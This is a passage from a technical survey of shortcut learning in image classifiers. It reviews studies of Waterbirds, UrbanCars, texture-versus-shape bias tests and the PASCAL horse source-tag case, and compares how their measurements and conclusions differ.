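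Memorising also explains why focusing more on the rare groups can fail. Sagawa and colleagues tried *group DRO*, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. With ordinary settings, worst-group accuracy reached only 76.9 per cent, because the network soon had almost no training loss in any group. It rose to 84.6 per cent with the strong penalty on weights, which made memorising pictures harder. The same penalty had made ordinary training worse. Group DRO also needs a label for every training picture's background, so someone has to identify the shortcut first.

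Puli and colleagues changed the loss instead. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the correct label's score rises, so training favours a large cue that raises most pictures' scores further. Their version penalises scores above a certain level, which pushes all pictures towards the same score. Only the reliable cue can do this, because the unreliable one raises some scores and lowers others. They report that networks trained this way relied less on shortcuts in several image and text tasks, even though the training data had no shortcut labels.

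### What makes a cue easy

Cues in a photograph have no given size, so Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish *predictivity*, how reliably a cue indicates the label, from *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two cues and varied these properties separately. One cue was right 90 per cent of the time, while the other was less reliable but up to 64 times as strong. They compared each trained model with the statistically best rule for the same data.

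Networks with nonlinear layers relied too much on the stronger cue, sometimes preferring it even when it was less reliable. Deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias, which limits what the two-weight example can explain. In that example, too, the bias fades with enough training. Puli and colleagues' linear model did rely on its shortcut, probably because its inputs included noise that it could use to memorise exceptions, whereas Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two cues.

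They also used several approximations to derive a formula for very wide networks with one nonlinear layer. Under this formula, the output is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of size and μ, where μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between a class's average value and the cut-off that separates the classes. μ is 1.64 for a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time and 2.33 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. The less reliable cue would therefore dominate if it were more than about 1.42 times as large as the other. By the same analysis, size has no effect in a linear network.

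In pictures, a cue can be more available because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The colour of each shape gave a clue to the label, and the network favoured the larger shape's colour even when it was less reliable. On pictures from Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99 per cent predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the two conflicted fell much further than it would have under the best possible rule. Accuracy rose when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

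Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in a real dataset than in generated data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. It also found that the class imbalance in Waterbirds acted as another shortcut. Landbirds make up 77 per cent of the training pictures, so a network does better by favouring "landbird" even before it has extracted anything from the picture. For a waterbird on land, this tendency and the background both favour the wrong label, whereas for a landbird on water the tendency counteracts the background.

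Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a cue's simplicity by the number of cut-offs needed to predict the label from it. Their simplest cue needed one cut-off, with all positive examples above it and all negative ones below. In the harder cues, positive and negative examples alternated in five or seven bands. When every cue predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one. Scrambling that cue reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the harder cues did not affect their answers.

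Shah and colleagues found the same in pictures of a handwritten digit above a vehicle, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone was right 95.4 per cent of the time. In another test on generated data, the simple cue predicted the correct label for 95 per cent of examples and each of the harder cues did so for all of them. The networks still used only the simple cue and were wrong on 5 per cent of new examples. The networks had enough data to learn the harder cues, because they reached 100 per cent accuracy when trained without the simple one.

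Counting cut-offs works for artificial data, but there is no obvious way to count them for a forest or a bird's bill. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field depends on partly artificial pictures because it lacks a rigorous definition of a feature. They give one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

A picture's content can also be divided by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested which frequencies networks learn first, using four artificial datasets. In each dataset, one class contained waves from only a single frequency band. The networks learned that class first whichever band it was,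 even the highest, although one might expect them to learn broad patterns first. How easily they learned a frequency depended on how well it distinguished one class from the others.

Wang and colleagues then worked with ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time, recorded how much the loss rose, and kept only the 5 per cent of frequencies whose removal raised it most. A ResNet-18 still recognised 80 per cent of zebras from those frequencies alone. It also classified 12 per cent of pictures of other things as zebras when they were filtered in the same way. Wang and colleagues call such a set a *frequency shortcut*. Some of these shortcuts correspond to textures and others to shapes or colours.

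Training on pictures with altered textures removed the zebra shortcut but created another. The network recognised 98 per cent of the filtered Siamese cats, but it also labelled 55 per cent of the filtered pictures of other things as Siamese cats.

### Learning rate and architecture

The learning rate, which is the size of each training step, might also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher rates reduced this reliance across several types of network and several datasets, including a version of Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons. They suggest that conflicting examples the network gets wrong with high confidence are important to this effect. Such examples also have the most influence on the weights in the two-weight model.

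*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) reports the opposite for convolutional networks, which were less likely to adopt a planted shortcut completely at lower learning rates. The two results may be compatible. In most of Barsbey and colleagues' artificial datasets, between 2.5 and 10 per cent of the training examples conflicted with the shortcut. If a planted cue matched every training label, there would be no conflicting examples to produce the corrective effect. For now, neither a high nor a low learning rate can be relied on to prevent shortcut learning.

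Suhail and colleagues also compared architectures and found that vision transformers were the most susceptible to shortcuts, especially those without positional encodings, the extra inputs that mark where each patch lies. When a shortcut was present, transformers without these encodings made almost no use of the rest of the picture. But Wang and colleagues found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and a transformer, and some of the shortcuts they identified in a ResNet-18 also worked on the transformer. Architecture may therefore affect which shortcuts a network learns more than whether it learns any.

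### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies many waterbirds in forests may have failed to learn what a waterbird looks like, or may have learned this but given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested these possibilities by placing the birds on a plain grey background. They made their own versions of Waterbirds, trained a ResNet-50 on each, and measured worst-group accuracy.

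| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When tested on pictures without a background, even the network trained only on pictures where bird and background matched recognised birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. It had learned to tell the birds apart, but it often classified a picture by its background when the two conflicted.

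Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network. They fitted the new layer by logistic regression, using a small set of pictures with equal numbers from all four groups. On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above the 91.4 per cent of a well-tuned group DRO, which retrains the whole network. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background no longer helped as much with the many pictures where it matched the bird.

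Earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many birds, had helped the network. But Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the top half matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training pictures, a new last layer could use the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the match was perfect, the original networks were wrong on every picture in their worst group. A new last layer still did well if the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but less well if it showed a vehicle. Shah and colleagues' finding that networks don't use the harder cue therefore holds for the output, but not always for the layers before it.

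This makes it risky to infer a network's decision rule from its internal features. The network computes the same features for every picture before and after retraining, so anyone who examined only those features would describe the two versions identically. But the network is wrong on a quarter of the pictures in its worst group before retraining, and on 7 per cent after.

The last layer's weights are easy to print but hard to interpret, because a single feature can respond to both birds and scenery. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, the network's logits for a picture are close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. To that extent, the network behaves like an additive model with two terms, much like the pneumonia risk score. But seeing those terms requires cutting the picture into bird and background and running each part through the network,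 which someone would do only if they already suspected the background. Retraining the last layer also requires a record of each picture's background, because the set of pictures must be balanced.

### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds was built with one context cue, but ordinary datasets can contain several that nobody added deliberately. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found one in ImageNet's "carton" class. Many of its training pictures have a watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or a contact person in Chinese characters. None of the carton pictures in the validation set have this watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent of pictures across all classes.

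The researchers then added a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, to every validation picture. The ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. The rise for cartons is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the overall fall. The average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points over all the pictures, so much of the fall probably has another cause, such as the watermark covering part of the object. CLIP models also became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons, and the web pictures used to train some of them include watermarked cartons too.

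Li and colleagues made UrbanCars to study two shortcuts under controlled conditions. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. An alley and a fire hydrant suggest a city car, and a forest road and a cow suggest a country car. Each cue matches the label in 95 per cent of training pictures, independently of the other, so both fail to match it in only 0.25 per cent.

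After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 averaged 97.6 per cent accuracy when the groups were weighted as in training. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. A model that adds up its cues can produce such a jump. Suppose the car adds 3 points towards the right answer, and the background and object each add 2, or subtract 2 when misleading. A positive total gives the right answer. If one cue is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, and the answer is still right. If both are, it is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the answer is wrong. Tests that alter one cue at a time can therefore greatly underestimate how much a model relies on context.

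Li and colleagues next tried to remove the shortcuts, giving each method labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below each model's average.

| Method | Labels used | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
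| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| New last layer | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New last layer | object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| New last layer | both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Correcting for one cue made the network rely more on the other, probably because both cues had been helping to reduce the loss. When training no longer rewards using the object cue, the network has more loss left to reduce by using the background, which is still easier to learn than the shape of a car. The effect was much smaller when only the last layer changed. With labels for both cues, group DRO improved on all three measures, but its average accuracy fell to 91.6 per cent.

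Methods that try to detect shortcuts automatically had a related problem. Some train a network briefly and assume that whatever it has learned is the shortcut. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6 per cent of validation pictures and the object in 60.6 per cent. After two passes, both figures were a little over 70 per cent. One such method, EIIL, reduced the background gap to 4.2 points when it used the network from the first pass, but the object gap grew to 24.7. With the network from the second pass, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap 6.8.

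Li and colleagues report the same trade-off on ImageNet, but the evidence there is weaker. For example, they retrained a network's last layer on pictures with altered textures but intact watermarks. Adding a watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before retraining. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures.

Their own method trains several last layers on top of the same network, each on pictures with a different cue altered, and combines the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars it reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It does not need shortcut labels for each picture, but someone has to know which kinds of cue to alter.

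More recent results on UrbanCars also vary widely. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 20.0 per cent after ordinary training. Three methods that use no shortcut labels, EIIL, SPARE and CSI, reached 23 to 32 per cent, while another, ShortcutProbe, reached 88.5 per cent. The paper's own method reached 94.1 per cent. Changing the background altered 1.0 per cent of that model's answers, compared with 22.9 per cent after ordinary training. However, this version of the method depends on a manually compiled list.

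## Texture, shape and colour: one question, three measurements, different answers

In Waterbirds, the bird and the background occupy different pixels, so researchers can separate them and test each one alone. A cat's outline, fur and colour are harder to separate because they share the same pixels. Several groups have studied which of these cues convolutional networks use, and they have reached opposite conclusions about nearly the same networks.

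### A cat with elephant skin

Many researchers used to assume that convolutional networks recognise an object by combining edges into parts and parts into a whole shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, three for each of 16 classes. The elephant textures were patches of skin. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their textures were pictures of many bottles side by side. The researchers then used a technique called style transfer to repaint the objects with the textures. This gave 1,280 pictures, 1,200 of which combine two different classes.

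Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons to show what they had seen. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks classified the same pictures. The *shape bias* of a person or a network is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the picture's shape and nₜ the number that match its texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

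People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG16. ResNet-50's top label for an image of a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by local texture, whereas people go by shape. They suggested that texture might be a shortcut, because training does little to make a network learn anything else if textures are enough to label ImageNet. Two of them, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, had recently introduced BagNets, which combine evidence from small patches of an image without using the patches' arrangement. A BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches had the correct ImageNet label among its top five for 70.0 per cent of pictures, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

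To test whether the bias came from the network's design or its training pictures, the team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Texture then no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent, so the design does not prevent a network from using shape.

### How cropping and blurring change the bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that much milder changes to the training pictures than using paintings also alter the bias. Engineers usually train on random crops, which can be as small as 8 per cent of the photograph. A small crop of a cat may show plenty of fur but little of the outline, so random cropping makes shape a less reliable cue. When they always cropped from the centre instead, a ResNet-50's shape bias rose from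 19.5 to 28.4 per cent.

They then kept the random crops but distorted the colours of some training pictures, blurred them and added noise, which raised the shape bias to 36.1 per cent. Also making each crop cover at least 64 per cent of the picture raised it to 48.7 per cent, and stronger distortions with three times as much training raised it to 62.2 per cent. Over these changes, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. Changing the architecture had less effect. A network that used attention, the mechanism behind transformers, instead of convolutions had a shape bias of 20.2 per cent, close to the 23.2 per cent of an ordinary network trained in the same way.

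Hermann and colleagues also used a linear decoder to test what AlexNet's last convolutional layer encodes. The decoder identified the shape of a hybrid picture 77.9 per cent of the time and its texture 65.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 6.25 per cent. AlexNet's own answers nevertheless matched the texture more often than the shape. The network had encoded shape, but shape had only a limited effect on its output, as with the birds in Waterbirds. The decoder's accuracy for shape declined in the layers after that one, which suggests that some of the shape information is lost just before the answer.

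### Objections to the hybrid pictures

Burgert and colleagues argue that the design of the hybrid pictures pushes networks towards texture and people towards shape. One of their objections is that style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour as well as texture, so a network that answers "chair" for a boat painted with a chair texture may have detected parts of chairs. Hermann and colleagues had raised a related worry, that the pictures are not independent of the networks under test because style transfer itself uses a network trained on ImageNet.

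The copied texture also covers the whole frame, including the background. To see why this matters, suppose that in an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape adds 4 points to the score for "cat" and the fur adds 3, while the strongest rival label has 3.5. "Cat" still wins without the fur, 4 to 3.5, but loses without the shape, 3 to 3.5. So for this photograph, the network relies on the shape and can do without the fur.

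Suppose the cat fills half the frame and style transfer covers the entire frame with elephant skin. If elephant skin counts as much as fur for the same area, global average pooling doubles texture's contribution from 3 points to 6, because the pattern now covers twice the area. "Elephant" then beats "cat" by 6 points to 4. The network relied on shape in the photograph, but it classifies the hybrid picture by texture.

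Geirhos and colleagues had made a version with white backgrounds, in which the texture fills only the object's silhouette. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these pictures, which is consistent with the objection. But they considered the pictures harder to interpret because the division between shape and texture is less clear. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) also used filled silhouettes, in a procedure closer to the one psychologists use with children. Filled silhouettes keep the object's outline but lose the contours inside it, such as those of a cat's eyes.

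The third objection concerns the people, who answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each class and may have prompted them to look for outlines. Geirhos and colleagues had asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's class. They still mostly chose the shape, which the team took to mean that people find shape very hard to ignore. But when Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that this group had named the texture correctly only 14.2 per cent of the time. The icons may have interfered, or people may be unable to recognise a bottle from its texture when it covers a car. In either case, people's near-total preference for shape is weak evidence of how they would choose between two cues that they could recognise equally well.

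### Removing one cue at a time

To avoid conflicts between cues, Burgert and colleagues propose removing one cue from ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remains. According to *Rethinking how models "see"*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the four researchers work, they originally wanted to compare networks for everyday photographs with networks for satellite images, for which the hybrid pictures were no use.

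They chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 classes and made four altered versions of each:

- To remove *global shape*, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To remove *local shape*, meaning the shape of parts such as a wheel or an ear, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid.
- To remove *texture*, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. It smooths fine detail but mostly keeps strong edges.
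- To remove *colour*, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph, again for a fifth of a second. They chose from an alphabetical list of class names instead of icons, or answered "not clear". The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each kept.

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
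| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture but only 28 per cent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Losing local shape also affected people most, though much less than it affected the network. CLIP's results were closest to those of people.

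The 28 per cent partly reflects how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. When the researchers instead accepted whichever class had the highest probability, accuracy without local shape was 36 per cent, and the order of the cues stayed the same.

The choice of photographs probably matters more. Most were those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Such pictures are likely to contain several strong cues, so removing one has little effect on accuracy. Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which also require much finer distinctions, the networks kept on average 62 per cent of their accuracy without texture and 24 per cent without local shape. Local shape mattered more in 88 per cent of the classes, but texture was also important, since removing it took away more than a third of the accuracy.

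Modern training more than doubled the ResNet-50's accuracy on finely shuffled pictures without changing its architecture. The modern recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, so the network might simply have adapted to tile edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overlap. In one control experiment, they drew the edges of an 8 by 8 shuffle onto intact pictures. Accuracy was 54 per cent for the standard network and 55 per cent for the modern one, so the modern network was no more robust to the lines. When they shuffled the tiles, the figures were 7 and 34 per cent. The modern network therefore seems to have become better at using what remains after shuffling. However, modern training does not guarantee this improvement, as the figures for EfficientNet show.

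### Colour in photographs, tissue and satellite images

Colour made the least difference in nearly every test on everyday photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks recognised objects on white backgrounds about as well in greyscale as in colour. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later compared ten networks in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. The networks kept between 88 and 99 per cent of their original accuracy in greyscale, and every network lost less from greyscale than from blurring or bending the picture.

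These results show that networks can usually manage without colour, because shape and texture are still there. They don't show how well networks classify images by colour alone. When Burgert and colleagues removed both shape and texture, accuracy fell almost to chance. Accuracy was higher when only texture remained, and highest when only shape remained.

Some ImageNet classes depended on colour much more than average despite having no typical colour, including sunglasses, swimsuits, ladles and coffeepots. For sunglasses and swimsuits, the classifier may have relied on the colour of the wearer's skin, which is part of the context rather than the object. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could do so by changing the colours of the skin and the object separately.

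Burgert and colleagues got different results when they trained ResNet-50s on five collections of medical images: tissue samples, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. Converting the images to greyscale lowered accuracy substantially in most collections, but didn't affect the chest X-rays, which were already greyscale. Shape mattered less than in everyday photographs, and texture mattered more for tissue and blood cells than for skin and retinas.

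Colour is often a legitimate sign of disease, and pathologists stain tissue to make use of it. But stains also differ between laboratories, so a network that relies on colour may be partly identifying the hospital. Converting images to greyscale removes both kinds of information, so this test cannot show how much the network relied on each.

Networks for satellite images lost the most accuracy when the filter removed texture, and converting the images to greyscale also reduced accuracy noticeably. That makes sense because classes such as farmland and housing have a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. But part of the difference from photographs may come from earlier training, since the satellite networks had started from random weights. When they started from ImageNet training instead, the losses from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20 per cent, and shape became slightly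 more important.

### A ratio can hide how much a network recognises

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find further problems with the shape-bias score from the hybrid pictures. A network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures has a shape bias of 80 per cent. So does a network that recognises 80 per cent of the shapes and 20 per cent of the textures, although it recognises ten times as many of each.

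This affects the original result too. In Hermann and colleagues' version of the test, a ResNet-50 matched the shape in 11.7 per cent of pictures and the texture in 48.4 per cent, which gives a shape bias of 19.5 per cent. The ratio excludes the remaining 39.9 per cent, in which the model matched neither. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), even a model with an untrained, random final layer had a shape-bias score for each class. These scores varied widely, as one would expect from meaningless answers.

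Kim and colleagues also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the hybrid pictures. The participants named 78 per cent of the shapes and 42 per cent of the textures correctly. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. A test of which cue people prefer is fair only if they can recognise both, and they often couldn't recognise the textures.

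They also object that the test allows only 16 answers. Suppose a network's first choice for a cat-shaped picture is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". Rabbits are not among the 16 classes, so the test records "cat" and counts it as a correct shape answer, even though it was not the network's first choice. For a group of convolutional networks, average accuracy on the hybrid pictures was 20 per cent for shape and 30 per cent for texture with restricted answers. When all ImageNet labels were allowed, it fell to 4 per cent for shape and 21 per cent for texture. But the effect on the ratio can be small. For a standard ResNet-50, allowing all labels lowered the shape bias from 22 per cent to a little under 20.

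### Testing each cue alone

REFINED-BIAS, the replacement that Kim and colleagues propose, tests shape and texture in separate images, using 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and the network sees only their contours, drawn in white on black. For the other ten, which have a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs, it sees only rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures, and agreed with each other much more than they did on the hybrid pictures.

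A network ranks all its labels for each image, and its score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label, so first place scores 1, second 0.5 and hundredth 0.01. Shape sensitivity is the network's average score over the shape images, and texture sensitivity is its average over the texture images. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches scored 0.72 for texture and 0.05 for shape. The low shape score is reassuring, because this network cannot detect how its patches fit together. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.57 for texture and 0.56 for shape, so it has almost no bias on this test.

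A network can be highly sensitive to a cue without relying on it. REFINED-BIAS measures whether a cue is enough for recognition, whereas removing a cue tests whether recognition fails without it. A network that can identify a strawberry from its surface might do equally well from its outline, so removing either cue alone would make no difference.

A network's preference for shape can rise while its sensitivity to shape falls. Adversarial training trains a network on pictures with small, deliberately misleading changes, so that such changes no longer fool it. After a strong version of this training, a ResNet-50's shape bias on the hybrid pictures rose from 22 to 74 per cent, but its shape sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and its texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.50. The rise in shape bias, taken alone, could easily be mistaken for an improvement in recognising shapes.

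Kim and colleagues treat the jump in shape bias as an error of the older test because they expected adversarial training to leave the preference unchanged. That argument is weak, since a test of preference is supposed to find out whether the preference changed. They also rely on expectations in one of their main reasons for trusting REFINED-BIAS, which is that it shows a stronger preference for shape after training methods designed to encourage one, while the hybrid pictures often do not.

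The ResNet-50's near-equal scores also depend on the choice of classes. Hourglasses supply the shapes and strawberries the textures, so the comparison is partly between easy shapes and easy textures. When the researchers used classes without such distinctive features, the expected effects of the training methods were no longer statistically significant. They take this as a reason to choose distinctive classes, but it also means the result may not apply to most of ImageNet.

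### What shuffling the tiles removes

Kim and colleagues also criticise the removal tests, arguing that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture and still depend on ratios. They report that the test fails to show the expected shift towards shape in networks trained to favour it. The complaint about ratios seems unfair, since the removal tests give a separate figure for each cue alongside the original accuracies. To make their comparison, Kim and colleagues had to turn those figures into a single preference score, which the removal tests were meant to avoid.

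The point about texture is stronger. A 6 by 6 grid cuts a 224-pixel picture into tiles about 37 pixels wide. Moving a tile doesn't change how fine fur looks inside it, but a coarser pattern, such as a giraffe's patches in a close-up, may be larger than a tile. Shuffling breaks up such a pattern, and the test result then includes that damage as a loss of local shape.

Burgert and colleagues checked whether shuffling preserves texture. They measured how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the picture consists of fine detail, and both scores were 1.000, meaning no loss. But the windows are only 11 pixels wide, so this check cannot detect damage to larger patterns. The scores are also capped at 1, so they cannot show the extra detail that tile edges add.

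Those edges have a large effect of their own. In the control experiment, drawing the lines of an 8 by 8 grid without moving any tiles reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54 per cent. The lines also interrupt real contours slightly, so not all of this drop is an artefact. The further fall to 7 per cent must come from moving the tiles, but that scrambles the parts of the object, any coarse pattern on it and the scene behind it at the same time. ImageNet-9 showed that the scene can matter too.

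Jiang and colleagues raise a more general problem. A fall in accuracy depends both on how much the network relied on a cue and on how much useful information the alteration destroyed. If shuffling destroys more information than the filter does, a network that used both cues equally would still seem to rely more on shape. To compare alterations fairly, the researchers estimate the damage without using the networks under test. They describe each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its detail at several scales and positions, and calculate

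J = spread between classes / spread within classes

A high J means the classes are easy to tell apart by these measurements. The damage done by an alteration is 1 − J(altered)/J(original). If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25.

They then blurred pictures to remove texture, bent them to distort shape, and compared the effects at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. By this measure, texture matters more than shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

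It is too early to treat this as the correct answer. The new test changed both alterations as well as the way of comparing them, and both new alterations probably tilt the result towards texture. Bending keeps neighbouring parts of an object connected, whereas shuffling separates them. A Gaussian blur softens contours along with fine detail. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it preserved 66 per cent of the shape score, compared with 80 per cent for the bilateral filter. Weaker contours may therefore explain some of the accuracy that the networks lost after blurring. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, pictures and measurements they chose.

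### What counts as texture

The disagreement is partly about networks and partly about words, because each test has its own working definition of texture.

| Test | What it treats as texture | Cue that seems to matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid pictures | whatever style transfer copies, including colour and pieces of contour | texture |
| Filter and shuffled tiles | fine detail that a bilateral filter smooths away | local shape |
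| Single cues | rearranged patches from inside an object | neither, in a ResNet-50 |
| Blur and bending, matched for damage | fine detail and sharpness that a Gaussian blur removes | texture |

The first two results are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues count a wheel, an eye or the neck of a bottle as a local shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same from place to place, and they accept that it can contain small shapes, so a crowd of bottles in their hybrid pictures is a texture. A network that detects bottle necks but ignores how the whole bottle fits together would therefore count as relying on texture in the Geirhos test and on local shape in the Burgert test. In both tests, a standard ResNet-50 makes limited use of an object's overall form, and it kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when the nine large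 tiles changed places.

"The model uses texture" could mean that the model classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict, that its accuracy falls when texture is removed, or that it can recognise objects from texture alone. The claim is also incomplete without a definition of texture and a set of test images. A result for one class may not hold for another, since *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* found that shape bias varies greatly from object to object.

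A zebra's stripes repeat across its body, so they count as texture in the sense that Geirhos and colleagues use, but they are also strong contours. The bilateral filter averages over about 12 pixels, so it would leave wider stripes visible. Stripes much narrower than 37 pixels would remain recognisable inside the shuffled tiles. A network that identified zebras only by stripes of intermediate width could therefore keep most of its accuracy in both removal tests and seem to rely on neither texture nor local shape. Zebras were one of the classes that shuffling affected unusually little.

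## The horse photographs with a source tag: finding a cue with attribution maps

The tests for shape, texture and colour examine cues that the researcher chose in advance, whereas an attribution map can draw attention to one that nobody had thought of. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known example of such a cue, found in a collection of photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade.

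### A tag in the corner

The collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, has 9,963 photographs and 20 classes, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on it. One was a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL pictures. The other used Fisher vectors, an older method that describes the edges in small patches of a greyscale copy of the picture. The method then summarises these descriptions for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and passes the resulting numbers to a linear classifier.

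The Fisher-vector model and the network were almost equally good at ranking pictures with a horse above pictures without one. Their average precision, which measures this, was 80.5 and 81.6 per cent respectively. But the network's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where some pictures had a small line of text naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, because they came from the same horse-themed website.

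The researchers checked this by editing pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the network was almost unaffected. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These are single pictures, but the whole test set shows the same pattern. The Fisher-vector model recognised a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without, while the network did about equally well on both.

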